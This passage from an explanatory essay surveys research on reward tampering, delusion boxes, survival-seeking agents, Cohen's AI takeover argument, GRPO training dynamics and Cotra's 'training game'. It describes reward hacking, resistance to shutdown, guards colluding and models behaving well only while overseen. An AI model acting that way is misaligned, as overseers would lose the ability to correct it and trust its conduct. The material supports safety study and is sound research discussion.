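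The *goal-seeking* agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose the agent can fake a won game of chess in one step, while an honest win takes 11. Ring and Orseau's bound on the probability is 2 raised to the number of steps for the fake minus the number for the honest win, or $2^{1-11} = 2^{-10}$. The agent will therefore choose the delusion box even if it thinks the chance that the box exists is only about one in a thousand. This threshold is low mainly because the agent discounts steeply, and a more patient agent would need better odds.

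The *prediction-seeking* agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. A designer might choose this utility to make the agent study the world, but the agent can earn it with less learning by using a delusion box. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining probability, so the less likely the true environment seemed at the start, the more errors the agent makes before settling on it. If that environment has a prior of 1/1,024, the agent needs about 10 errors. If all the environments that contain a delusion box have a combined prior of 1/8, about 3 errors are enough to establish that there is a box of some sort. The agent can then program the box to show only zeros and predict zero every time, so it has no reason to make the other 7 errors.

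The *knowledge-seeking* agent has roughly the opposite aim, which is to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some future time. The box doesn't help much with this, because every environment with a box could have produced any observations the agent writes for itself. Those observations can never bring the remaining probability below the 1/8 that those environments started with, while exploring the inner environment can bring it down towards 1/1,024. So the agent will not use the box consistently, though it could still do so occasionally.

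The argument strictly applies only to a version of this agent that already predicts the results of its actions correctly. Ring and Orseau expect similar behavior from a version that has to learn to make these predictions. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI, since it is the only one of the four that behaves as designed. That is a rather weak recommendation, because the agent resists the box by having no task whose completion could be faked. It would learn all about a dirty floor, for example, but would have no reason to clean it.

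Using the box also has different drawbacks for the other three agents. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they can no longer observe the world. The reward-maximising agent has to falsify only one number, so it can go on observing and reasoning as well as before (which matters for the same paper's argument that it would come to behave like a survival agent). Everitt and Hutter make a related point about engineering, that an agent sharing one camera with its reward function has some reason to keep the picture accurate, because it needs the information too. With separate cameras, the agent no longer has that reason.

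### What a reward can tell an agent

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to believe in the box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give a reason why a capable agent would take the possibility seriously without having found anything like a box. Their agent must learn its goal from its observations. People send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, and it must work out what. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and, as Cohen and colleagues put it, "no observation can refute that".

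Michael Cohen explains this with a thought experiment about a magic box in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The box correctly displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, with a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Because the box already solves the problem of measuring what people want, any remaining problem comes from how the measurement reaches the agent.

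Two hypotheses explain all the rewards the agent has had so far. In the *distal* model, the reward equals the number on the box, while in the *proximal* model, it equals the number in front of the camera. Other hypotheses involve the wire or the memory cell. The agent can test the first two by putting a sheet of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 1, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal model correctly predicts 1.

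The experiment can only favor the hypothesis that reward is whatever arrives through the channel, because those are the rewards the agent learns from. The hypothesis that reward depends on the distant cause fits only while the channel reports that cause accurately. If an agent never interferes with the channel, both models work equally well for it, and it never finds out how they differ.

One of the podcast's hosts suggests teaching the agent the difference by putting paper in front of the camera during training and marking the rewards that follow as invalid. Cohen replies that the proximal model can still fit the corrected rewards. If people press a button to cancel a false reward, the model becomes "what the camera sees, as long as nobody presses the button", which is only a little more complicated. Cohen says that enough corrections might make the proximal model so complicated that the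 agent would ignore it, and would like researchers to find out whether they do.

### Six assumptions and what follows from them

The ambiguity alone does not make an agent dangerous. Cohen's interview lists six further assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a human does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes understanding what information is worth.
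3. It does not start with a large bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments that would separate the two models are cheap.
5. If the agent has a rich enough set of possible actions, some way of taking control of its reward probably exists, and the agent is likely to find it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one in a game that it is possible to win.

An agent can find a test worthwhile even if it gives the proximal model only a small probability of being correct. Suppose that probability is 1%, the agent earns 0.5 per step honestly, and it could secure 1 per step if the model turned out to be correct. Running the test means giving up one step's honest reward. Over a future of $N$ steps, the expected gain is about 0.01 × 0.5 × $N$, which exceeds the 0.5 given up once $N$ is above 100. An agent that plans 1,000 steps ahead will run the test, but one that plans five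 steps ahead will not. Cohen expects sufficiently shortsighted agents to be exceptions, and describes them as cases where the assumption that experiments sacrifice little reward fails.

Chess programs are exempt for another reason. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler than the hypothesis that the program runs on a computer on Earth, in a physical system that could deliver reward without a win. It is also hard to see how an agent could test the second hypothesis by moving pawns. But for an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras, computers and the people who run them, the proximal model adds very little complexity. An agent can also violate the assumption about rational planning. Cohen says he has designed one that does, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy the assumption.

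An agent that accepts the proximal model tries to keep the camera seeing a 1 for as long as possible, and people with access to the camera could interfere. Cohen argues that if all six assumptions hold, the agent's best plan is to take over the world and direct all available resources towards protecting the channel. It would use energy that people need to grow food for even a small reduction in risk, such as the risk of a comet strike, because it has no other use for that energy. In *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford news item about the paper, Cohen asks whether laws could ensure that nobody ever deploys such agents and whether researchers could build advanced agents that avoid the assumptions.

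Cohen also does not expect other AI systems to be reliable guards. If the guards also learn their goals from rewards, a more capable agent can offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse. Two equally matched agents could share the work of protecting both reward channels. A host proposes giving one agent the goal of preventing the other from achieving its goal, and Cohen answers that this would be unstable because any small advantage could decide the contest.

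Whether tampering would lead to takeover depends heavily on how people would respond. Cohen thinks an agent that tampered without taking over would lose its reward, because people would notice and switch it off. By the same reasoning, an agent that understands this but is too weak to take over should keep working honestly, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence of what it would do with more power.

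### Objections to the argument

The podcast's hosts ask why an agent would take over the world when it could edit a memory cell to hold the highest value. Cohen answers that the edit alone would gain the agent little, because people would find that it had stopped working and shut it down, so the maximal reward would last perhaps a day. To keep the reward, the agent would also need to secure the computer, which would again bring it into conflict with people. This answer holds for an agent that counts reward over a long future, but not for one that looks only a few steps ahead, which could make the edit and do nothing more.

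Another of their objections is that the two models may be a distraction, because any agent that fears interruption has a motive to seize power, even if it values exactly the right thing. Cohen partly agrees, since an agent convinced of the distal model might also seek power to keep the number on the magic box high. But that number tracks how good the world is, so whatever the agent did with its power would by assumption be good. And if the reward came from a person typing in how satisfied they were, an agent with the distal model would have to consider that the person might not be satisfied with a takeover.

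The most fundamental objection is that trained systems may not aim at reward at all. One host cites Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* and illustrates the idea with dog breeding. If a breeder picks the dog from each litter that does best at a task, the resulting dogs may be excellent at it without ever learning that anyone was scoring them.

Cohen's first answer is that an agent that must master one unfamiliar video game after another cannot know in advance what each game requires. It has to treat some of its observations, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of what it should do, and "reward" in the argument refers to these observations. The second answer is that an agent that gets far more reward than any person could is probably trying to get it. Cohen accepts that a system with narrow training can end up just doing its task. In that case, Cohen says, one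 side's claim that the agent wants to win at chess describes the same thing as the other side's claim that it believes reward comes from winning.

These descriptions differ slightly. If an agent *believes* that reward comes from winning, an experiment could overturn that belief. An agent that values winning, like Omohundro's chess machine, could learn exactly how its reward reaches it and still have no reason to change its behaviour. The video games do not show which kind of agent a capable system would be. A person trying a new game also watches the score to learn what the game requires, but usually does not think that editing the score would count as playing well. Cohen's example shows that a general agent has to learn from scores, but not that it must regard a score it has faked as a success.

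### Scoring the history or the modelled world

If a goal that consists of a signal is so easy to satisfy falsely, designers might give the agent a utility function over something else. Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value* proposes agents that maximise a utility function over their whole *interaction history*, the complete record of what they have observed and done. Dewey calls this observation-utility maximisation. At each step the agent picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

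$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_{\text{now}}, a)\, U(h)$$

where $h_{\text{now}}$ is the record so far, $h$ is a complete record that might result, and $U$ is the utility function. The reward signal has disappeared from the formula.

The name is a little misleading, since the record contains actions as well as observations, and including the actions makes it useful against tampering. "Swept the floor, then saw a clean room" and "put a photograph over the lens, then saw a clean room" end with the same picture, but $U$ can score them differently because the actions differ.

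Everitt and Hutter show that a reward function of this type can always rule out input tampering, provided that some fixed policy reliably performs the task. The function rewards the agent only as long as the agent's record matches that policy. In their grid, it would reward only an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops. They acknowledge that this has little practical use, because anyone who could write such a function could program the policy directly. A useful function has to reward success by routes that its designers did not foresee, so it may also reward a clever fake.

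Any function of the record is also limited to what the record contains. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* objects that AIXI can optimise only over its input, not over parts of the world it cannot observe, so it would hack its input channel if it could. A utility function over whole histories does better against crude fakes, but it cannot penalise dirt in a cupboard that the agent never opens. As a partial answer, Everitt and Hutter suggest rewarding the agent only when it is clear that it has completed the task, which gives it a reason to open the cupboard.

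Dewey extends the idea to agents that are unsure which utility function is right. *Value learners & wireheading* explains this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who is equally likely to be at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and finding out where the person is reduces the total by 0.1. If the drone judges by its current mixture of goals, delivering to either place is worth 0.5 and the information is worth nothing. The drone has a reason to ask only if it judges each future by the utility function it would have by then, which makes asking worth 0.9.

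The drone cannot gain by choosing an easy goal, so it avoids the hedonistic agent's mistake, though the two cases look similar. A rule fixed in advance determines how likely each utility function is, given each possible record. In the formula, the average of the possible utility functions, weighted by those probabilities, replaces $U(h)$. That average is a fixed function of the record, so overwriting a memory cell does not change the rule the agent uses to evaluate its plans.

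The protection weakens when people supply the updates. The essay proposes a test: if the agent had a magic button that could rewrite human brains, would it expect to gain by pressing the button? An agent that sorts pictures of handwritten digits might press it, if the people who correct its sorting could be made easier to please. One remedy is to have the agent predict those corrections with a model in which its actions cannot influence them. The model would be false, but the agent would lose its reason to press the button. (Value reinforcement learning is a later attempt at a related problem.)

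No real agent can evaluate every possible future, so it has to approximate, which causes further trouble. The essay considers an agent that looks only $N$ steps ahead. It cares about a particular stretch of time and wants its successor to care about the same one. It therefore has a reason to modify itself to look $N-1$ steps ahead at the next step, then $N-2$, and so on until it no longer plans at all.

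Bill Hibbard's 2012 paper *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes that the utility function should instead score the agent's *belief state*. An agent that plans usually maintains this summary of what it thinks the world is like, given everything it has seen and done. Observations then matter only because they keep the beliefs accurate. If the agent puts a photograph over its lens, it still remembers the dirty floor and knows why the picture has changed, so it still believes the floor is dirty and its score stays low.

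For this to work, the agent's model has to represent the thing that the designers care about. Everitt and Hutter point out that training a model to predict observations encourages this only if future observations might reveal that thing. Their grid meets this condition because the agent can undo its tampering. If it tries to add a fifth fake diamond, all the fakes disappear and its view clears. To predict well, the model therefore has to track where the real diamond is. If the fakes were permanent and covered everything, the real diamond's position would not affect any future observation, and the model could predict just as well without tracking it.

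The utility function also has to read the belief state correctly, and the meaning of a belief state can change as the model learns. Suppose the function treats the first of two numbers as the probability that the floor is clean. At first, the model encodes 90% confidence in a clean floor as (0.9, 0.1), and the function returns 0.9. After more training, the model might encode the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). The function would then return 0.1, and the agent would have a reason to make the floor dirty.

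Everitt and Hutter consider two ways to handle this. An agent that foresees such changes may try to keep its model as it is, just as the realistic agent protects its utility function, and this could stop it from learning. An agent that plans as though it will always use its present model has no incentive to influence future models. They prove this on the assumptions that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The meaning of this agent's beliefs is then stable enough for someone to work out in principle, but until someone does, the agent may still find belief states that the reward function evaluates wrongly.

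Designers would probably have to train the function that reads the agent's beliefs, because a capable agent's belief state may be just a long list of numbers inside a neural network. They might train it on people's ratings of the results of the agent's work. As long as the raters see the room accurately, the beliefs "the floor is clean" and "the rater will see a clean floor" go with the same ratings, so the trained function could end up rewarding either one. If it rewarded the belief about the rater, the agent would again have a reason to use the photograph.

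## What a system does once its reward is guaranteed

Suppose the photograph works, so the robot's reward is at its maximum and nothing it does to the floor can raise it. The robot would stop there only if it had nothing to lose from a shutdown, and that depends on what it has altered.

### Indifference and survival

A planning agent stores the reward for the current step at a memory address, and a separate routine calculates a plan's value by adding up the rewards in each possible future. An agent that fixes the address at 1 will collect a reward of 1 at every step while it runs. If the agent instead rewrites the routine to give every plan the highest possible value, then cleaning, standing still and shutting down all have the same value.

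When every action leads to the same reward, the theory doesn't predict which one the program will take, though it will still do something. Ring and Orseau's formal agents break ties by taking the first action in a fixed lexicographic order. A real robot's choice might depend on rounding errors or on the order in which a programmer listed its motors. Such arbitrary behaviour would probably accomplish little, but that is a guess about engineering and doesn't follow from the theory.

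An ordinary reward-maximiser also has no particular reason to rewrite the routine. Before the change, it ranks plans by the rewards it expects to find in memory, and rewriting the routine puts no reward there. It could still become indifferent by accident. The hedonistic agent, which evaluates the future using its future utility function, could too, but only if the new function also returns 1 for the time after a shutdown.

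The more natural result of deliberate tampering is an agent that gets 1 at every step until somebody switches it off, and nothing afterwards. If the chance of shutdown is $p$ at each step, its expected total is

$$1 + \gamma(1-p) + \gamma^2(1-p)^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.999 and a 1% chance of shutdown, this comes to about 91. Cutting the chance to 0.1% raises it to about 500, and removing the risk would raise it to 1,000. The reward per step is at its maximum in all three cases, so the whole gain comes from running for longer.

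To reduce the risk from 1% to 0.1%, the agent would accept up to 154 steps with no reward, during which it would still face the 1% risk. An agent with $\gamma$ at 0.9 wouldn't give up even one step's reward, because the same reduction in risk only raises its total from about 9.2 to 9.9. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes an agent with a sharper cutoff, which picks actions only for the reward in its current episode and so gains nothing by securing its reward for later episodes.

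These figures assume that reward has a maximum. Without one, no edit can guarantee the highest reward, and the agent always has a use for more memory in which to store a larger number. Yampolskiy lists the possibility that a machine could convert the matter of the universe into memory for this purpose. If rewards are capped at 1, the extra memory is useful only as protection.

### The survival agent

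Ring and Orseau argue that a short-circuited agent can behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep running.

In this part of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. At each step, the agent also chooses the next version of its code, and the environment returns the code that will actually run. They define a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

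A reward-maximising agent acts like the survival agent in one special case. The reward-maximising agent already knows how its environment works, and it has a box that lets it fake its reward while still seeing everything else, including the true reward. Its code can take only two forms, the original and a "simpleton" that always makes the same move and sets the box to output zeros. The original always sets its reward to 1 and the simpleton never gets 1, so the reward is 1 at exactly the steps where the code is intact. This is the survival agent's utility function, and the two agents look equally far ahead, so they choose the same actions.

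This result depends heavily on the restriction to two programs. If there were a third program that set the box to output a reward of 1 forever but was too simple to plan anything, a reward of 1 would no longer require the original code. In a world without threats, the agent would value becoming that program just as highly as staying as it is. The agent is protecting its reward supply, and it has a reason to protect its own intelligence only if defending that supply requires intelligence.

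Ring and Orseau expect agents that have to learn about their environment to end up behaving like the agent in the special case. This seems plausible wherever people might delete or rewrite the program, since a deleted program collects no reward.

A survival agent isn't necessarily ambitious, however. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent for one step whenever it takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes safe. They suggest that the goal-seeking agent, which can't watch for danger while it feeds itself false observations, might first look for a safe state and use the box there. It could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, which would affect people nearby in very different ways.

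### When shutdown is the better option

So far, we have assumed that shutdown is worth 0 and running is worth more. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that a designer can build in this assumption without noticing, and that an apparently trivial change reverses it.

Martin and colleagues study AIXI and a version of it that knows its environment. The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies and receives no more observations. They prove that a reward-maximiser treats this chance exactly like a chance of entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. If all rewards are positive, the agent that knows its environment avoids any action that means certain death, and if they are all negative, it takes such an action as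 soon as it can.

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent of this type does, but here it does, because the reward for death stays at 0 while the others change. The table applies this to an agent that has already secured its highest possible reward, with $\gamma$ at 0.999.

| Range of rewards | Reward per step after tampering | Total at a 1% risk of shutdown | Total at a 0.1% risk | What the agent prefers |
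|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 91 | 500 | To keep running |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| −2 to −1 | −1 | −91 | −500 | To shut down |

When rewards range from −1 to 0, an agent that has not yet tampered with its reward can stop receiving negative rewards either by short-circuiting its reward or by dying, and it has reason to choose whichever is quicker and more certain. A designer can avoid this by explicitly including a reward for death in the agent's model, so that this reward shifts with the others when the scale changes.

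Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could exploit the effect. Most proposals for a "tripwire" that stops a dangerous AI need someone to specify a condition that the AI must not violate, and a clever enough AI might get around it. An agent with negative rewards needs no such condition, because it would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a relatively safe way to self-destruct is a hard design problem. For instance, an agent that could not reach its own off switch might have a reason to provoke people into shutting it down.

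Their paper also shows that AIXI, a learning agent, becomes more confident that its environment is safe with each step it survives, whatever the true risk, because no agent can learn from its own death. Suppose an agent starts with even odds between no risk and a 1% risk of death per step. After 500 steps, it considers no risk about 150 times as likely. Presumably it would then put less effort into protecting itself, even though the danger hadn't changed. It need not think that it is immortal, though, since an agent that has always kept away from a cliff has no evidence that jumping off is safe.

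### What happens to its abilities

Ring and Orseau point out that a reward-maximising planner with a delusion box can still observe and reason, unlike a human drug user. It can even keep improving its model of the world, because it learns that model from observations, not reward. The prediction-seeking agent is much worse off. It needs to look at the world to stay safe, but looking exposes it to observations it may fail to predict, and each failure lowers its utility.

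A model in training depends on reward in another way, because the training algorithm uses reward to adjust the model's weights. Many language model developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the spread of the scores. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly the update makes that answer more or less likely.

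*ExTra* (2026) proves that when every answer gets the same score $c$, the part of the update that comes from reward vanishes. The average is also $c$, so every score differs from it by 0. The algorithm normally divides this difference by the spread of the scores, but the spread is also 0, so by convention it sets the advantage to 0 instead. This holds for any $c$, so the model learns nothing from reward whether every answer gets a perfect score or a zero. Training often includes a separate penalty that pulls the model towards an earlier version of itself, and only that penalty remains in the update.

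*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect in ordinary mathematics training, with no tampering. The researchers used 512 attempts from a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to find problems on which every attempt scored the same. The penalty dominated the updates on those problems.

Whether a model keeps tampering depends on how long the effect of each act lasts. Suppose it must tamper anew in every answer. In a group of eight, seven answers tamper and score 1, while the eighth does the task honestly and scores 0.4. The average is 0.925 and the spread is about 0.2, so each tampering answer has an advantage of about 0.4 and the honest one about −2.6. Training therefore strongly discourages honest work whenever it reappears. But if one answer permanently rewrites the scoring program, every later answer scores 1, honest or not. Training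 then no longer reinforces tampering, and the penalty for drifting from the earlier model may slowly restore something like that model's behavior while the reward stays perfect.

Africa and Ting's training procedure subtracts a running average of past scores from each new score. If something fixes every future score at 1, the average takes time to catch up, and until it does, the algorithm reinforces every answer the model gives, including gibberish. For example, if the average starts at 0.4 and keeps nine-tenths of its old value at each step, the next answer has an advantage of 0.6 and the one after that 0.54. The advantage falls to about 0.21 by the eleventh answer and 0.003 by the fifty-first.

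Reinforcing every answer equally does less damage to the model than it might seem to, because making one answer more likely makes the others less likely. Suppose a model gives a good answer 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, its preference is measured by the log-odds of the good answer, and both answers get an advantage of 0.6. Leaving out the learning rate, a good answer raises the preference by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and a bad answer lowers it by 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The average change is 0.7 × 0.18 − 0.3 × 0.42 = 0. The model drifts at random, by smaller and smaller amounts, until it stops changing.

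So guaranteed reward stops this kind of learner from improving but does not systematically make it worse. A model that was already capable when the updates stopped would stay capable, though its knowledge would gradually go out of date. By contrast, Africa and Ting's models had to give themselves high grades to get high reward, and one of them largely abandoned its task.

### The Lebowski theorem

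In 2018, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach tweeted that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". Bach called this the Lebowski theorem, after the contented idler in the film *The Big Lebowski*. A blog post that helped popularise it, *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, calls the tweet tongue-in-cheek and contrasts it with Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Such an AI could instead change itself so that it no longer cared about paperclips. The post also quotes a 1971 novel by Stanisław Lem in which clever machines first work out whether it is easier to do a job or to get out of it.

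People now use the joke as a serious argument that advanced AI would fail harmlessly, but Bach drew a different lesson. In *The Ghost in the Machine*, a talk at the 35C3 conference later that year, Bach describes a monk who spends 20 years learning to produce pleasure by meditation and decides not to have children. Evolution selects against such people, so the problem is small for humans. But anyone who builds an AI to serve them has to ask how long it will do so before it opts out. Bach doubts that even cryptography could protect a reward function from a machine that can take a soldering iron to its own brain.

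*Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* (2018) lists a version of the theorem in which no AI will bother *after* hacking its reward function. This is a separate claim, and it is false for any agent that gets reward only while it is running and can reduce its risk of being shut down.

Bach's version applies only to an AI that counts a hacked reward as a success. Tomasik (2014) makes the same distinction as the one between the hedonistic agent, which judges a rewrite by the utility function it would install, and the realistic agent, which judges it by its present one. Tomasik expects simple learners to short-circuit by accident and get stuck, like a light-seeking robot pressed against a bulb forever, and expects sophisticated agents mostly to avoid it. This nearly reverses the theorem, since the systems that short-circuit are the ones too simple to be much of a threat. Tomasik is unsure,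 partly because some real AI systems have reportedly short-circuited themselves.

The essay *The Lebowski Theorem* suggests two replies a defender might make. The first is that if designers reward a chess machine for the number in a counter, it is wishful thinking to expect the machine to prefer "real" wins to a larger number. The second is that the critics are inconsistent, because they think an AI could understand winning at chess so well that no fake would satisfy it, yet also think it would be extremely hard to make an AI understand an instruction to avoid catastrophes.

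The first reply is sound for a machine whose goal is the counter itself. The second confuses understanding a goal with having it. Omohundro's chess machine refuses to fake its wins because it values winning, but it could understand what people mean by a catastrophe without wanting to avoid one. A goal that can't be met by faking can also still be the wrong goal, such as making paperclips. The essay's own answer is that designers will have many chances to get the safeguards wrong, and that any one failure could be catastrophic.

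One commenter on the essay objects to the words "bother" and "harder", which seem to assume that the AI is lazy. A planner weighs the time a plan takes and the risk that it will fail, not effort itself, and both can make an easy hack worth less than a hard task. The commenter adds that many people pursue goals that are much harder than getting drugs. This shows that intelligence alone doesn't lead to short-circuiting, though people may not be the kind of reward-maximisers the theorem describes.

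The theorem's comparison also leaves out what an agent might do after the hack. Hacking the reward function might take one step, but the farsighted agent in the shutdown calculation would then accept 154 unrewarded steps to make its reward more secure, which is a harder task than the hack itself. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about AI takeover has the same structure. Another commenter points out that an AI facing shutdown for hacking its reward could first build a second AI to guard it. Even an AI that intended to do nothing after the hack might leave something dangerous behind.

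The remaining, narrower claim is that an AI that values a signal, knows how to fake it and looks only a short way ahead may well fake it and do little else. The comments also suggest that an AI that refuses to fake its reward would look for the easiest shortcut that it didn't regard as cheating. For example, a paperclip maximiser might reason that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips, and stop working.

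### Removing a harmless failure

If short-circuiting makes some systems harmless, preventing it could be a mistake. On this view, a system that finds an easy way to maximise its reward while it is still fairly weak has no use for greater intelligence, so it never becomes a serious threat. Researchers who make tampering difficult or unattractive remove this safeguard. The next system may have other flaws that appear only when it is much more powerful, so moderate progress on safety could be worse than very little.

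A system that can guarantee its own reward may have no further use for greater intelligence, but this limits the system only if developers let it keep changing its reward. Even developers who care nothing about safety have good reason to prevent that, because they want the system to do its job. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that looks at a photograph of a clean room instead of cleaning. When Eurisko kept changing its own standards, Lenat moved the code for its reward function out of the part of the program that it could modify, and continued his work. A farsighted agent would also still have a use for greater intelligence, because it could use it to defend its reward.

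The worry is more serious for an AI with several motives. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that if an AI wants high scores, developers should consider giving it high scores as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. Suppose it earns 0.5 per task and could get 1 by seizing control, or 0 if the attempt failed. It has reason to try if its chance of success is above 50%. If developers instead promise it 1 for cooperating, it should try only if it is more confident of succeeding than of the developers keeping their promise. According to the essay, this probably won't hold back an AI vastly more powerful than humanity.

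The same essay also shows how satisfying the harmless wish could give a worse one more influence over what an AI does. If an AI's motives are 90% a wish for high scores and 10% a wish for power, then once its score is guaranteed, the wish for power directs most of its behaviour. The essay compares this to a government that feeds its opponents, who then have more time to organise a rebellion. The AI would still be more cautious than one that wanted only power, because its wish for a high score would make it afraid of getting caught. But the guarantee helps if the remaining 10% is a wish to be useful, so developers need to know what else the AI wants before they satisfy its wish for a high score.

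In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Anders and Alex propose keeping the harmless failure on purpose. When flawed training rewards cheating, it might teach a model to deceive or seek power. They would first give the model a mild wish to score well on the task at hand, hoping that training would strengthen that wish instead. During use, the developer would truthfully tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. Every action would then earn the same score, so the model's other motives would determine what it does.

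The proposal came before any published results, and it lists several ways the approach could go wrong. A model may have learned to cheat as a reflex, for instance by always ending a program early so that its tests appear to pass. A guaranteed score would not stop this, because the reflex doesn't depend on wanting the score. A model may also persist largely because it wants to score well, so one that used to try again after every failed test might give up early once its score was certain.

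## Whether training produces systems that seek reward

The agents in the formal arguments seek reward by definition, because they rank every plan by its expected reward. This definition doesn't apply to language models, and training one on scores may or may not make it seek high scores.

### Turner's argument

The best-known argument for doubting that training produces systems that seek reward is Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Cohen's interviewers raised it against the takeover argument. Turner mainly discusses policy-gradient methods, a family of training algorithms that includes GRPO and the procedure Africa and Ting used. In these methods, reward strengthens whatever computation came before it.

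In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts a piece of trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is processing information about trash, cans and arm movements, so training strengthens patterns such as "if there is trash in the middle of the picture, grab it". Training would also strengthen a wish to have the button pressed, but only if that wish already existed and was contributing to the robot's behaviour.

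Suppose the robot later learns how the button works. It can then predict that pressing the button would change its weights and make it press the button more often. But so far it has learned responses to trash, and none of them makes this prediction a reason to press. In this respect the robot resembles Omohundro's chess machine.

Turner accepts that training could produce a system that seeks reward. If a system often thinks about reward just before getting some, training will strengthen that habit of thought too. But this depends on the system having such thoughts during training, so the use of a reward isn't enough to show that the system seeks it.

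### Why a rare action can stay rare

A small calculation shows how much the history matters. Suppose a policy has two actions, doing the task and tampering, and tampers with probability $p$. A *softmax* policy computes $p$ from a number $\theta$, which measures how strongly the policy favours tampering:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

The expected reward is $J = p R_{\text{tamper}} + (1-p) R_{\text{task}}$. Policy-gradient training moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises $J$, by an amount proportional to

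$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{tamper}} - R_{\text{task}})$$

The factor $p$ appears because training can reinforce tampering only when it happens, and the factor $1-p$ appears because a policy that tampers nearly every time can hardly tamper more often.

If tampering gives 0.5 more reward than the task, the push towards tampering is 0.045 when the probability of tampering is $p = 0.1$. When $p$ is one in a million, the push is about 0.0000005, which is 90,000 times weaker. With a learning rate of 1, the policy takes about 27 average updates to go from $p = 0.1$ to an even chance of tampering, and about two million if it starts at one in a million.

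Those are averages, and a single run can go differently. A model that starts with one-in-a-million odds of tampering on each attempt and makes 100,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of never tampering. If it tampers once, the odds rise only to about 1.6 in a million. GRPO raises the odds more, because it divides by the spread of the scores. If only one attempt in a group of eight tampers, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 however small its gain, and the odds rise to about 14 in a million at the same learning rate.

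The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives some evidence that real training works roughly like this. Beam's developers wanted to predict, from a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning, which behaviours that training would spread. A behaviour's starting rate was informative, but they predicted better by combining it with the behaviour's advantage under the reward function, in an equation with the same $p(1-p)$ factor. They used such predictions to suppress habits like unnecessary formatting. Those habits are very different from tampering, and the equation is easier to apply to common behaviours than to one that may never occur. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the starting point strongly affects where training ends.

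The two-action policy leaves out an important feature of neural networks, which is that the same weights produce many different answers. Reinforcing one answer in a network therefore changes the chances of others, and not only because they compete. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation in which the change in one answer's probability depends on the rewards for other answers, including answers to other prompts. Tampering could thus become more likely before it has ever happened if training reinforces similar behavior, such as reading the test files to find out what a program should do.

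Language models also start out knowing a lot about graders, tests and cheating, because people write about these things. Any particular way of tampering may be extremely rare at first, but the thought "what will the grader check?" is common and useful on almost every task. Turner's argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that models will learn to tamper than against the claim that they will learn to think about what the grader checks.

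### The case for expecting reward-seeking

In the 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Ajeya Cotra imagines a company that uses human feedback to train one powerful model, nicknamed Alex, on a wide range of tasks. Her argument starts from the predictable errors that raters sometimes make, such as preferring a flattering answer to an accurate one or missing a shortcut that hides a problem.

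A model that gives whatever answer it expects raters to reward scores as well as an honest model when the raters are right, and better when they are wrong. If raters reward the wrong answer on 5% of tasks, the honest model averages 0.95 and the reward-seeking model averages 1. Correcting the raters' mistakes narrows this gap, but each correction also teaches the model more about what raters notice.

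Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game". The model doesn't have to want reward for its own sake, since a high score is useful for many other goals if low-scoring models get retrained or replaced. Either way, Cotra expects the model to behave well while people can catch and correct it, and to stop behaving well when it no longer depends on their approval.

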